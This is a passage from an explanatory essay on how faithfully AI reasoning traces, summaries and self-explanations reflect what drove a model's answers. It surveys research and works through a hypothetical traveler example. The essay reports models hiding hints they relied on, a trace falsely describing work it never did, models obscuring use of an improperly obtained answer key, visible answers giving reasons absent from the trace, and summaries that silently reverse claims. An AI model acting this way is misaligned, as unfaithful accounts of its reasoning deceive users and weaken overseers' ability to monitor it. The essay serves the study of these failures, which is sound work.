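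Arcuschin and colleagues also did not prove that the model leaned toward an answer before it produced its argument. Reordering a question might change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then actually reason from those facts to the wrong answer. This could explain many of the pairs in which the model cited different facts, but not the pairs in which it used the same facts and changed only its argument. Those made up 18 percent of unfaithful pairs for the median model.

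They also found traces that misdescribe the work done. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for which exponents n an equation has whole-number solutions, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 up. The final answer was correct, but the trace contains no such examination. A faithful summary of this trace would repeat the false description.

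### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can test whether a trace reports a particular influence by adding that influence to the question. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes giving models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer A. When the hint affected the answer, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

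Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning for hard math and coding problems made it mention the hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28 percent on one test and 20 percent on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to choose them more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings, fewer than 2 percent of its traces mentioned doing so.

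Later figures are higher for many models, but they vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran open-weight reasoning models 41,832 times and found that they acknowledged hints at overall rates from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied by type of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5 percent of the hints that appealed to consistency. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Differences in hints, questions and grading make these numbers hard to compare with Anthropic's, so the higher figures don't establish a steady improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its trace, which is a change in the other direction.

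Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. A model could therefore use a hint to answer them without writing about the hint.

### When the model needs to write

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easier and harder questions by trying to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. They used three methods: applying a probe to the model's activations, cutting the trace off and making the model answer, and giving the text so far to another language model.

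On MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, well before the outside reader could tell where the trace was heading. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did, where 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The two figures were closer for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

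*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for written arithmetic. The answer a model gives when interrupted usually becomes correct, and stays correct, only near the end of the trace. Information about carried digits was readable from the activations much earlier, when the model could not yet give the right answer.

When a probe can read an answer from a model, the model may not have decided on that answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) stopped Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong option in its reasoning. Their probes identified the option it was about to name 96.6 percent of the time, but its eventual answer only 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. A probe may therefore be reading the next word. This can't explain the results of Cox and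 colleagues, who took their readings where the next word was not the answer. It probably doesn't explain those of Boppana and colleagues either, because a similar probe that Han and colleagues used with Qwen3-8B on recall questions read the eventual answer far better than the next option.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) complicates the division between easy and hard questions. For nine open models on seven benchmarks, the researchers checked at each step whether the activations already favored the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the trace. The two matched on only 61.9 percent of steps, and the match tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more. In 58 percent of the mismatches, the internal preference had stopped changing while the text continued. Replacing the text of those steps had almost no effect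 on accuracy.

These findings are compatible if a model needs the early part of a trace to reach the answer and writes the rest afterward. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also finds a sharp point in traces where the answer becomes settled. But Li and colleagues' measure is rough, because they count a trace as having reached the answer once the answer appears, even if the model mentions it only as one possibility. A trace that states its conclusion late can also still contain the right reasons for it.

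### Measuring how much passes through the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that don't require a hint or a reversed question. If a trace is faithful, they argue, what matters in the prompt should affect the answer by way of the trace. They set three conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** The trace leaves little doubt about the answer, so H(answer | trace) is low, where H measures uncertainty.
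- **Completeness.** Once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(prompt; answer | trace) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity.** Changing the trace changes the answer.

The traveler's notes are sufficient if they show that the key desk will be closed, so the station is the better choice. They are incomplete if the prices in the traveler's message also directly affected the answer, and unnecessary if the model would have recommended the station whatever they contained.

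Jia and colleagues test completeness and necessity by preventing the answer's tokens from drawing on either the prompt or the trace, then measuring how far the answer probabilities shift. In a made-up example, the model normally gives the station a probability of 95 percent. The probability falls to 94 percent when the answer can't draw directly on the traveler's message, and to 60 percent when it can't draw on the notes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of such shifts, is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, so most of the influence seems to run through the notes. Jia and colleagues also use gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes at each token, to compare the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the trace's.

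Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models given science questions with hints. According to a panel of language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The sufficiency and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful, but blocking the trace gave the reverse ranking. Blocking the prompt was unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer, which is common in well-trained models. They therefore rely mainly on gradients. However, comparing only two models is a weak test, since even a worthless measure would rank them correctly half the time.

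Blocking the prompt also may leave some of its influence in place, because the model computed the activations for its notes with the traveler's message in view. Those activations can carry the price comparison to the answer even if the notes never mention price. The test would count this influence as passing through the trace, but a reader could not find it in the words.

### A trace can carry a computation without describing it

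*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trace is best understood as the stored state of a computation, the information the model needs to continue. It compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. Before each wipe, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write down results they expected to need, but not all the thinking behind them, and they might use abbreviations that mislead anyone else.

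The paper's mathematical example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, by adding one number at a time to a list: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number depends on all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get 42, but the list does not include the rule. A different program could add 10 to every number it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtract 10 at the end. It would get the same answer, but anyone who read its list literally would be wrong about every number.

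If a trace works like this list, a model can restate it perfectly and still leave out how it got from one line to the next. If asked to explain those steps, it would have to work out a rule or invent one.

The evidence supports the claim that traces often leave out influences, at rates that vary widely. This is weaker than what Levy and colleagues treat as established, that traces are not faithful explanations. Showing that a model could use a private code is not evidence that it does. On Boppana and colleagues' science questions, another model reading the ordinary text of DeepSeek-R1's trace improved its predictions about as fast as the probe did. That would be unlikely if the words meant something else to DeepSeek-R1. A trace can also be both a state and a description, just as a line of long multiplication stores a result for the next step and shows where that result came from.

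### Which restated traces are informative

A restated trace is most informative when the model could not have reached the answer without writing, as in a long calculation or a search that rules out options one by one. The answer then depends on intermediate results in the trace, and a correct restatement includes those results. It may still omit how the model produced each one, and it may include steps the model wrote after the answer was settled.

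Whether a model needed its written reasoning depends on whether it had another way to reach its answer, such as a remark in the prompt, a remembered fact or a tendency to answer "yes", and not on the question's difficulty alone. Anthropic found that models tended to mention hints less often in their traces on harder questions, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But a hint supplies an answer that the model would otherwise have to work out, so a hard question with a hint may need no more writing than an easy one.

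A model can usually answer questions of recall, taste and quick plausibility without written reasoning. The traveler's question is one of these. With two apartments and a handful of facts, the model could easily choose without notes, so repeating the line about the key desk is weak evidence that the desk affected the choice. If the traveler had instead listed twelve apartments with different nightly rates, cleaning fees and discounts, and the model had worked out each total in its notes before recommending the cheapest, those totals would very likely have determined the answer.

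## What is lost when reasoning is restated or shortened

A summary of a model's reasoning is easier to check than an explanation of its answer, because anyone who has the trace can compare the summary with it. (The comparison can't show whether the trace itself was accurate.)

Every summary leaves something out, so anyone checking one has to decide which omissions matter. Suppose the model's notes on the apartments were a page long. The model first favors the harbor apartment for its view and compares the wifi. It then finds that the key desk closes before the train arrives, considers whether a neighbor could hold the keys, and chooses the station apartment. The notes also mention that the booking site earns a higher commission on the station apartment. The model's one-line summary is, "The harbor's key desk closes before you arrive, so take the station."

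The summary leaves out the wifi, presumably because it made little difference. This is omission by importance, which is expected in a summary. But the model may have left out the commission because it would look bad, whether or not it affected the recommendation. That would be omission by acceptability. The summary also presents a search as a tidy argument. The model first chose the harbor, but someone who reads only the summary would think it had reasoned straight from the key desk to the station.

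A counterfactual test can show whether the wifi mattered. It is harder to show that a detail was left out because it seemed less respectable, since that requires two details that are equally important but not equally respectable. A change in the order of the reasoning is easy to see by comparing the texts.

### From the trace to the answer

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared models' traces with their visible answers. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with six kinds of misleading hint. One hint cited a professor's opinion, and another was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young kept the 10,506 responses in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, then searched each trace and answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor", "expert" and "authority".

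| Where the hint words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The first two rows add up to 9,222 traces that mention the hint. In 3,402 of those cases the answer mentions it too:

3,402 ÷ 9,222 ≈ 0.37

About 37 percent of the answers mentioned a hint that the model had written about in its trace. When an answer mentioned the hint, the trace did too 98.6 percent of the time. But the trace also mentioned the hint for 82 percent of the answers that left it out, so its absence from an answer was poor evidence that it was absent from the trace.

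The share of cases in which hint words appeared in the trace but not in the answer varied widely, from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word. Larger models don't seem to be reliably more open about hints, since the figure was 88.3 percent for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and 58.9 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

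The kind of hint mattered as well:

| Kind of hint | Responses | Trace only |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Details of the grading | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| Visual pattern | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

Models seem to omit some hints because relying on them would look bad. Deferring to a professor is respectable, and when the trace mentioned the professor's role, about 60 percent of the answers repeated it, compared with roughly a quarter for the improperly obtained answer key. But this does not seem to explain why models most often dropped the appeal to consistency, since agreeing with an earlier answer is also respectable.

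### Why the 37 percent is hard to interpret

These models had to answer a multiple-choice question, not restate their reasoning, and many replied with a single letter. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned correctly about lung anatomy and reached A, then switched to C to match the supposed answer key. Its whole answer was "C". The typical trace was more than 4,000 tokens long. A one-letter answer leaves out every reason, so it can't show that the model disclosed its reasons selectively.

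The keyword search can match traces that don't acknowledge a hint's influence. The words for some hints included "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long trace that never mentions the hint. A trace can also mention the hint without acknowledging any influence. The search found words about authority in about 97 percent of the traces with a professor's hint, but a language model that judged whole traces in Young's earlier study found that 53.9 percent acknowledged the hint.

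The search could also miss an acknowledgment in the answer. Step-3.5-Flash justified one answer as "indicated by the provided answer key". For that hint, Young searched for "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", none of which appears in that phrase. He describes such wording as laundering the source, which is fair because it hides how the model got the key, but readers still learn that the model relied on one.

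Two smaller problems affect the figures. About 6.5 percent of the responses hit a length limit, which could have cut off part of the answer, though Young estimates that this changes the overall rates by at most about 3 percentage points. A model can also choose a wrong option without being influenced by the hint, in which case it has no influence to disclose.

The answers that did give reasons are more revealing than the total. Young read more than 60 cases closely. In one, about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a medical reason for option B, but the hint favored D. The model's visible answer was D, arguing that diabetes dilutes the urine, leaving fewer minerals to encrust the catheter. According to Young, that argument appeared nowhere in the trace. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its trace that it would not state that option D was false, "to avoid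 confusion".

One of these is a replacement for the trace and the other is a deliberate omission, so neither is a shortened version of it. They also affect what the model can say later, because once a service removes the trace, the visible answer is all the model has left of its written reasoning. If someone then asks DeepSeek-R1 why it chose D, it can restate the argument about dilute urine perfectly and still give a reason it never used.

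### What a shorter explanation gives up

If a one-letter answer is too short to be informative, longer explanations might be better. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* by extending their earlier test from 62 models to 75. The test checks whether explanations mention the inserted words that changed an answer. They gave the models trained to follow instructions five versions of the prompt. Four asked for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and the fifth did not specify a length.

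With Qwen 2.5 72B, the concise explanations scored higher on the correlation between mentioning a word and being influenced by it, but they weren't necessarily better at naming causes. Random words seldom change an answer, and on one of the three sets of questions only 1.4 percent of them changed this model's answer. When real causes are that rare, mentioning irrelevant words lowers the correlation much more than missing the few that mattered.

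A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose researchers insert 1,000 words and 14 of them change the answer:

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a word that changed the answer | 5 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Mention a word that did not | 50 of 986 | 400 of 986 |
| Correlation | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood ratio for a mention | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Likelihood ratio for silence | 0.68 | 0.48 |

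The short explanations get twice the score despite missing nine of the 14 causes. Asking a model to be brief makes a mention stronger evidence that the word mattered, since it multiplies the odds by 7 instead of 1.8. But a word's absence from a short explanation is weaker evidence that it didn't matter.

Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a single measure that covers all lengths. For each length, they plot the rate at which explanations mention words that mattered against the rate at which they mention words that did not, then take the area under the curve. A model scores 0.5 if its explanations give no information about which words mattered, and 1 if they are perfect. Larger models scored higher within each family. Training models to follow instructions gave users control over length, but it did not clearly improve the trade-off between the two rates.

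The model wrote a new explanation for each length, sometimes before its answer and sometimes after, rather than shortening a longer one. The inserted words were also innocuous adjectives and adverbs, such as "exultantly", which a model has no reason to hide. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on questions like these and still conceal the influences people would object to. Their results concern how omission varies with an influence's importance, and they don't answer the traveler's question about the commission.

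### A search turned into an argument

Shortening also changes which kinds of thinking are visible. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) had seven reasoning models solve 3,138 math problems, from grade-school exercises to competition questions. A language model divided each trace and each visible solution into steps, then sorted the steps into six types from a scheme teachers use to classify learning. The types include evaluating, such as checking a result, and applying, such as carrying out a calculation.

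Evaluating made up 18.8 percent of the steps in the traces and 5.4 percent in the solutions. Applying rose from 33.9 to 44.9 percent, and recalling facts or restating the problem rose to 27.8 percent, so these two categories together made up nearly three-quarters of the steps in the solutions.

These percentages are shares of steps, so when the solution is shorter than the trace, the drop in evaluation from 18.8 to 5.4 percent understates how much checking is lost. In a hypothetical 100-step trace with a 20-step solution, the number of checks would fall from about 19 to about one. The labels seem reliable, since two people who independently labeled 1,633 steps agreed closely with the language model, but that test did not cover how the model had divided the text into steps.

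Much of this loss is harmless. In one printed trace, a model finds that a mechanic earned $520 on Thursday and $480 on Friday, subtracts to get $40, and then repeats all the calculations. Someone who wants the answer doesn't need the repetition. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues call the compression "expected", because the models were asked for a solution, which doesn't normally include rechecking or revisions.

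Those second thoughts can still help someone decide whether to trust the answer. In the same study, correct traces more often moved from a calculation to a check of it, while incorrect ones more often went back and forth between analyzing and evaluating. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, a statistical model that used these patterns would rank the correct one higher 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for a model that used only trace length. A polished solution would leave out most of the patterns behind this modest improvement.

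Doubt can disappear in the same way. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared traces with the explanations that followed them in eight small models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, focusing mainly on cases where a cue or a change of setting had altered the model's answer. In one example, the trace contains a remark that the result isn't among the options and that there might be a typo or a miscalculation, but the explanation gives option A as the correct answer "based on the provided information". In all the models, traces that contained guessing or hesitation were sometimes followed by confident explanations. In the two smallest, more than 30 percent of these responses ended with a different answer from the one in the trace.

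For the traveler, losing the model's doubts could matter more than the missing commission. "The harbor's key desk closes before you arrive" sounds equally firm whether the model was certain or doubtful about the closing time. A summary that kept the reason but left out the doubts would pass a simple check for whether it includes the right factor.

### Shorter reasoning is not a summary

A user can also get a shorter text by asking the model to reason briefly. Yang and colleagues tried this by giving models a token budget. The reasoning trace fell from 78 to 33 percent of Qwen3-8B's whole response, so the model shortened its reasoning far more than the part a user would normally read.

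Under the budget, models also became less likely to mention the cue that had changed their answer. Yang and colleagues treat this as a form of "scheming" and warn that models may evade supervision. The drop could also simply be an effect of length. They counted a cue as withheld only if it appeared in neither the trace nor the explanation, and a shorter response has less room to mention it.

Condensing a finished trace can't change the model's answer, but imposing a budget on the reasoning can, because it changes the reasoning that produces the answer. When Yang and colleagues imposed a budget or made the models skip the trace altogether, the models' answers varied more with irrelevant cues. A short trace written under a budget therefore records different reasoning and can't show what a longer trace would have contained.

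### Whether values affect what is dropped

To separate acceptability from importance, researchers have to keep a claim's place in the text the same and change only how a model is likely to regard it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with document summaries in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and contradicted it in the other. Both presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study, so a summary had equal reason to include it.

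A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. The measure is the difference between two rates:

gap = P(faithful | claim the model accepts) − P(faithful | claim the model rejects)

All 22 models and training versions tested faithfully summarized a larger share of the claims they accepted than of the claims they rejected, with gaps ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It faithfully summarized about 99 percent of the claims it accepted, but only 66.7 percent of those it rejected.

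Disagreement over plain facts produced some of this gap. In a variant where models answered a question about the document in one sentence, the gap averaged 9.5 points across 19 open-weight models on factual and mathematical claims, where no values are at stake. It averaged 30.6 points on subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, but only 0.5 points on contested moral and political questions, where the researchers assume that models hold no confident belief. So a model is more likely to alter a claim it thinks is false, and much more likely if the claim is also harmful or offensive.

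Training seems to be part of the cause. Zahraei and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with and without examples meant to make it safer. After the stage that teaches a model to prefer some replies over others, the gap on sensitive subjects was 7.5 points smaller in the version trained without those examples, though that version did slightly worse on factual subjects.

Readers can notice some summary failures more easily than others. Before preference training, 90.9 percent of the summaries of sensitive documents by Tulu-3 70B, an open model, were faithful, and 6.2 percent stated the opposite of the source without warning. After preference training, 36.3 percent were faithful and 46.9 percent stated the opposite without warning. Claude Sonnet's failures were mostly easier to notice. It refused to summarize 46.6 percent of the sensitive documents, which lets readers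 know that something is missing, and silently reversed only 1.3 percent.

The reversals may be largely due to the artificial documents, which presented false claims with the authority of a major study. Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation and found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. Softening was far more common, as when a summary reports that a post "claims" something the post states as fact.

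An instruction to report the source faithfully helped most models but made five of 15 worse. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B often reported an offensive claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction barred it from adding its opinions, which ruled out the disclaimer, and its faithfulness on socially sensitive documents fell by 26.3 points. A traveler who asks for "just the summary, no commentary" could have a similar effect on a model that reports awkward facts only when it can comment on them.

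These experiments used other people's documents. A model will usually agree with its own trace, so disagreement alone should seldom distort a summary of its own reasoning. The risk is greater when the trace contains something training discourages, such as a hidden commission, an improper source or an offensive motive. Hao and colleagues' experiment with planted reasons is consistent with this, since Qwen3-235B disclosed a plausible reason about four times as often as a hateful one. But that experiment asked for explanations rather than summaries, and the hateful reasons were also much stranger. A direct test would ask a model to summarize each of two traces that differ only in how acceptable one influential consideration is.

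### The summaries that companies show users

Most people who look at a commercial model's reasoning are reading a summary. On the newest Claude models, Anthropic hides even the summary unless the developer asks for it, and OpenAI's summaries are also optional. Google charges developers for all of Gemini's thinking tokens but returns only a summary.

Anthropic began summarizing Claude's thinking for users fairly recently. An older version of its *extended thinking* documentation describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 as returning its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries. At first, Anthropic said that only about 5 percent of Claude 4's traces were long enough to need summarizing and that users saw the rest in full.

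Anthropic explains that a separate model summarizes Claude's reasoning and that the reasoning model never receives the summary. A provider's summary is therefore not a regenerated justification in the usual sense, because the summarizer didn't make the choice and can only report what is in the trace. This removes one source of error, since the summarizer isn't justifying its own answer, but the summarizer can still leave out or soften a passage that its own training discourages.

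A summary's wording can make it hard to notice that the reasoning has been restated or shortened. In OpenAI's sample, a developer asks for the capital of France, and the summary gives a first-person account of considering "just a hint" of the city's charm, then settling on a direct answer. It reads like the model's own notes, but it comes from what OpenAI calls a summarizer. OpenAI's models differ in whether they offer a "concise" or a "detailed" summarizer, so a user who switches models may see less reasoning even if the new model reasoned just as much.

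Sometimes the reasoning summary is missing entirely, but this is not evidence that the model answered without reasoning. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on the company's behalf describes missing summaries from o3 as "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the model has tools available.

The companies make different claims for these texts. Anthropic states that summarizing preserves the "key ideas" of Claude's thinking. Google goes further and advises developers to study the summaries when a reply disappoints them, because they can see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion". That depends on the trace as well as the summary. If the trace named the real cause 60 percent of the time and the summary kept it 80 percent of the time, a developer would find it in 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent,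 of summaries. (Both rates are invented.)

To keep the "key ideas", a summarizer also has to judge from the text which ideas are important. In Anthropic's sample, the summary lists the three divisions that lead to the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. These are obviously important because each one is needed for the next, and anyone can check them. A hint's importance can be harder to see. A trace can contain thousands of tokens about anatomy and only one sentence about the answer key that determined the answer, and a summarizer that judges importance by length would keep the anatomy and drop the answer key.

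Users can't find out how often this happens, because only the provider has both the summary and the trace to compare. An outsider could test the summarizer only indirectly, by planting a hint that changes the answer and counting how often the summary mentions it. If a summary didn't mention the hint, they still wouldn't know whether the summarizer had dropped it or the model had never written it down.

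## What agreement between explanations shows

A traveler who doubts the reply about price can ask again. If the model answers "It's cheaper" ten times in a row, price will seem more credible as the reason than it did after one reply. Researchers also rely on agreement, because they usually can't observe the original process. They make four different comparisons:

- whether a model gives the same reasons each time someone asks;
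- whether its explanation matches its reasoning trace;
- whether its explanation matches what it does when someone changes the input;
- whether different models give the same reasons.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail others. If it always cites price, its explanations agree perfectly, even if its notes were about the key desk and it would recommend the station at any price.

### Asking ten times

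Suppose again that the model cites price 60 percent of the time when price drove the answer and 50 percent of the time when it did not. One citation has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If ten citations were independent, their ratios would multiply:

0.6¹⁰ ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

A traveler who started at even odds would end up about 86 percent confident that price drove the answer. Citations are independent if, once we know whether price drove the answer, one citation doesn't make the next more likely.

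But suppose the model has a stock explanation for each question and repeats it whenever anyone asks. It would then cite price all ten times on 60 percent of the questions where price drove the answer, and on 50 percent of those where it did not. The ratio for ten citations is the same as for one:

0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2

The traveler stays at about 55 percent no matter how often they ask. Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and we can't tell where from a series of identical replies.

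If the service has deleted the notes, asking the model again can show only how it tends to explain this recommendation, not what happened in the run that produced it.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how stable such explanations are. They had Claude, GPT and Gemini models match invented clients with financial advisors, or rate how risky a prompt was, and then name the three factors that had most influenced their answer. When models named the factors in their own words, 93 percent of the entries in the advisor task changed on a second asking. When models had to choose from a fixed list of names, 24 percent changed, so rewording accounted for much of the apparent instability. The researchers used the fixed list because it made the factors easier to test, and they warn that a repeatable explanation need not be correct.

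Unstable reasons are a warning sign, though they don't prove an error. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), which covers models that judge whether two records describe the same thing, reports that explanations of the same prediction often disagreed when the prompt changed, so the prompt's wording must have influenced the reasons. But several factors may have contributed to the answer, and each explanation may mention a different one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that models can also give different answers to identical input, so two explanations may differ because they come from runs that differed.

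### The same reasoning for opposite answers

Stability is a bad sign when a model gives the same reasoning for opposite answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026) looked for such cases in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* by giving eight models factual questions and a document containing a wrong answer. In one version, the model saw its own earlier answer before the user presented the document as a source they had found. In another, the user told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Each model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

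In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer in one version and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases that credited a source, such as "the document says", and used a language model to score how alike the two pieces of reasoning were. The average similarity was 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same, so reasoning for opposite answers was 96 percent as similar. Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140, and subtracting that baseline barely changes the result:

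(0.784 − 0.140) ÷ (0.817 − 0.140) ≈ 0.95

One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, who was a politician according to the document. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described from memory a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. Once it added that another Tsutomu Seki might have been a politician, and accepted the document's answer. The other time it wrote that "politician" did not fit these details, and rejected the document's answer.

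This example also suggests that the 96 percent figure could be high even when the reasons differ, because a similarity score covers the whole text. The two passages share a biography and differ mainly in the one sentence that gives the reason. Removing the phrases about sources may have removed reasons too, since the models had to decide whether to trust a source. The two versions also gave different instructions, which could have changed the answer without changing what the model knew about Seki.

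GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning was reliably less similar when its answer changed. In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o cited specific facts in one version and expressed uncertainty in the other. No model had more than 13 pairs, so the other models may differ from GPT-4o less than the results suggest.

The confidence ratings were somewhat more informative than the arguments. On obscure questions, a model was more likely to follow the document when it expressed lower confidence. Jeripity Venkata therefore advises people who monitor models to watch expressed confidence. But whether a model had known the answer beforehand explained only about 2 percent of the variation in its confidence, and for Claude the link between confidence and the decision reversed from one version to the other.

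These models wrote their reasoning before answering. Most of it restated what they knew about the subject and fit either answer, whereas a rationalization written afterward would at least change with the answer.

### Matching the trace

A high rate of agreement between explanations and traces can also mislead. Suppose the key desk is the deciding factor in the notes from 90 of 100 runs. A model that cites the key desk every time will match its notes in 90 percent of runs without using them. To show that its explanations depend on the notes, the model would have to cite the desk more often after notes about the desk than after notes about price.

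Agreement can also be lower than it looks from the visible reply. In the three model versions for which Jeripity Venkata could compare private reasoning with the reasoning shown to users, the private reasoning was less similar across opposite answers (0.709, against 0.787 for the visible text). This difference came mostly from Gemini, and suggests that a reply can obscure changes that are apparent in the private reasoning.

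### Testing an explanation against behavior

A stock explanation is less likely to pass if researchers test it against what the model does. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations that a second run could check. In their example, Llama 2 70B rejected an applicant for a senior software job. They asked it for a small edit to the résumé that would change its decision, and it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. They then gave it the edited résumé in a new conversation, because the old one showed that they wanted a different answer, and it accepted the applicant.

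They also had models list or black out the words an answer depended on, then checked whether the model could still answer without them. The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, the edits worked best for Llama 2, the lists for Mistral, and the blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's edits were reliable only on the film reviews.

Researchers still use these checks. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to models trained to explain themselves better. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) has the model edit its explanation instead of the question, then answer again with the edited explanation as supporting text. This is a weaker test, because the model may change its answer simply by following the edited explanation.

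A model can pass the résumé check without self-knowledge, because almost anyone would guess that a computer science degree helps with a software job. Madsen and colleagues accept this, and would call an explanation faithful if the model imitated people well enough in both its decisions and its explanations. A rationalization can therefore pass whenever the model decides the way people would expect.

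### Measuring one rate without the other

Many studies measure only the first of the two citation rates, which in the traveler's case would be the 60 percent but not the 50. The word-insertion test has this flaw. A model fails it only by leaving out a word that changed the answer, so it can pass by repeating the whole question.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading this can be. Llama 2 70B failed the test on 24.1 percent of the relevant commonsense questions and 29.3 percent of those about whether one sentence follows from another. Its explanations looked better on the commonsense questions, but there they repeated much of the question, including inserted words that made no difference. The correlation between a word's effect and whether the explanation mentioned it was only 0.083 on the commonsense questions, compared with 0.411 on the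 others.

The way researchers calculate the score can also inflate it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) notes that if the score covers all examples, an edit that leaves the answer unchanged can never count as a failure. If 14 of 1,000 edits change the answer and the explanations mention none of them, the score is still 98.6 percent.

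### Whether these tests measure faithfulness at all

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that the common tests of faithfulness all measure self-consistency instead, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The tests compare a model's outputs without examining how it produced them. A model could therefore pass while using one internal process to answer and another to explain, and the two might not even share weights.

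They ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results conflicted. On one task, Llama 2 7B scored anywhere from 1 to 65 percent depending on the test. GPT-2, which barely reacted to edits, scored 0 on several tests and 100 on others. (Some tests concerned explanations written after the answer and others concerned reasoning written before it, so they had no reason to agree completely.)

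Their own measure estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. Suppose price contributes 0.2 to the recommendation and the key desk 0.8, but the figures are reversed for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity:

(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.47

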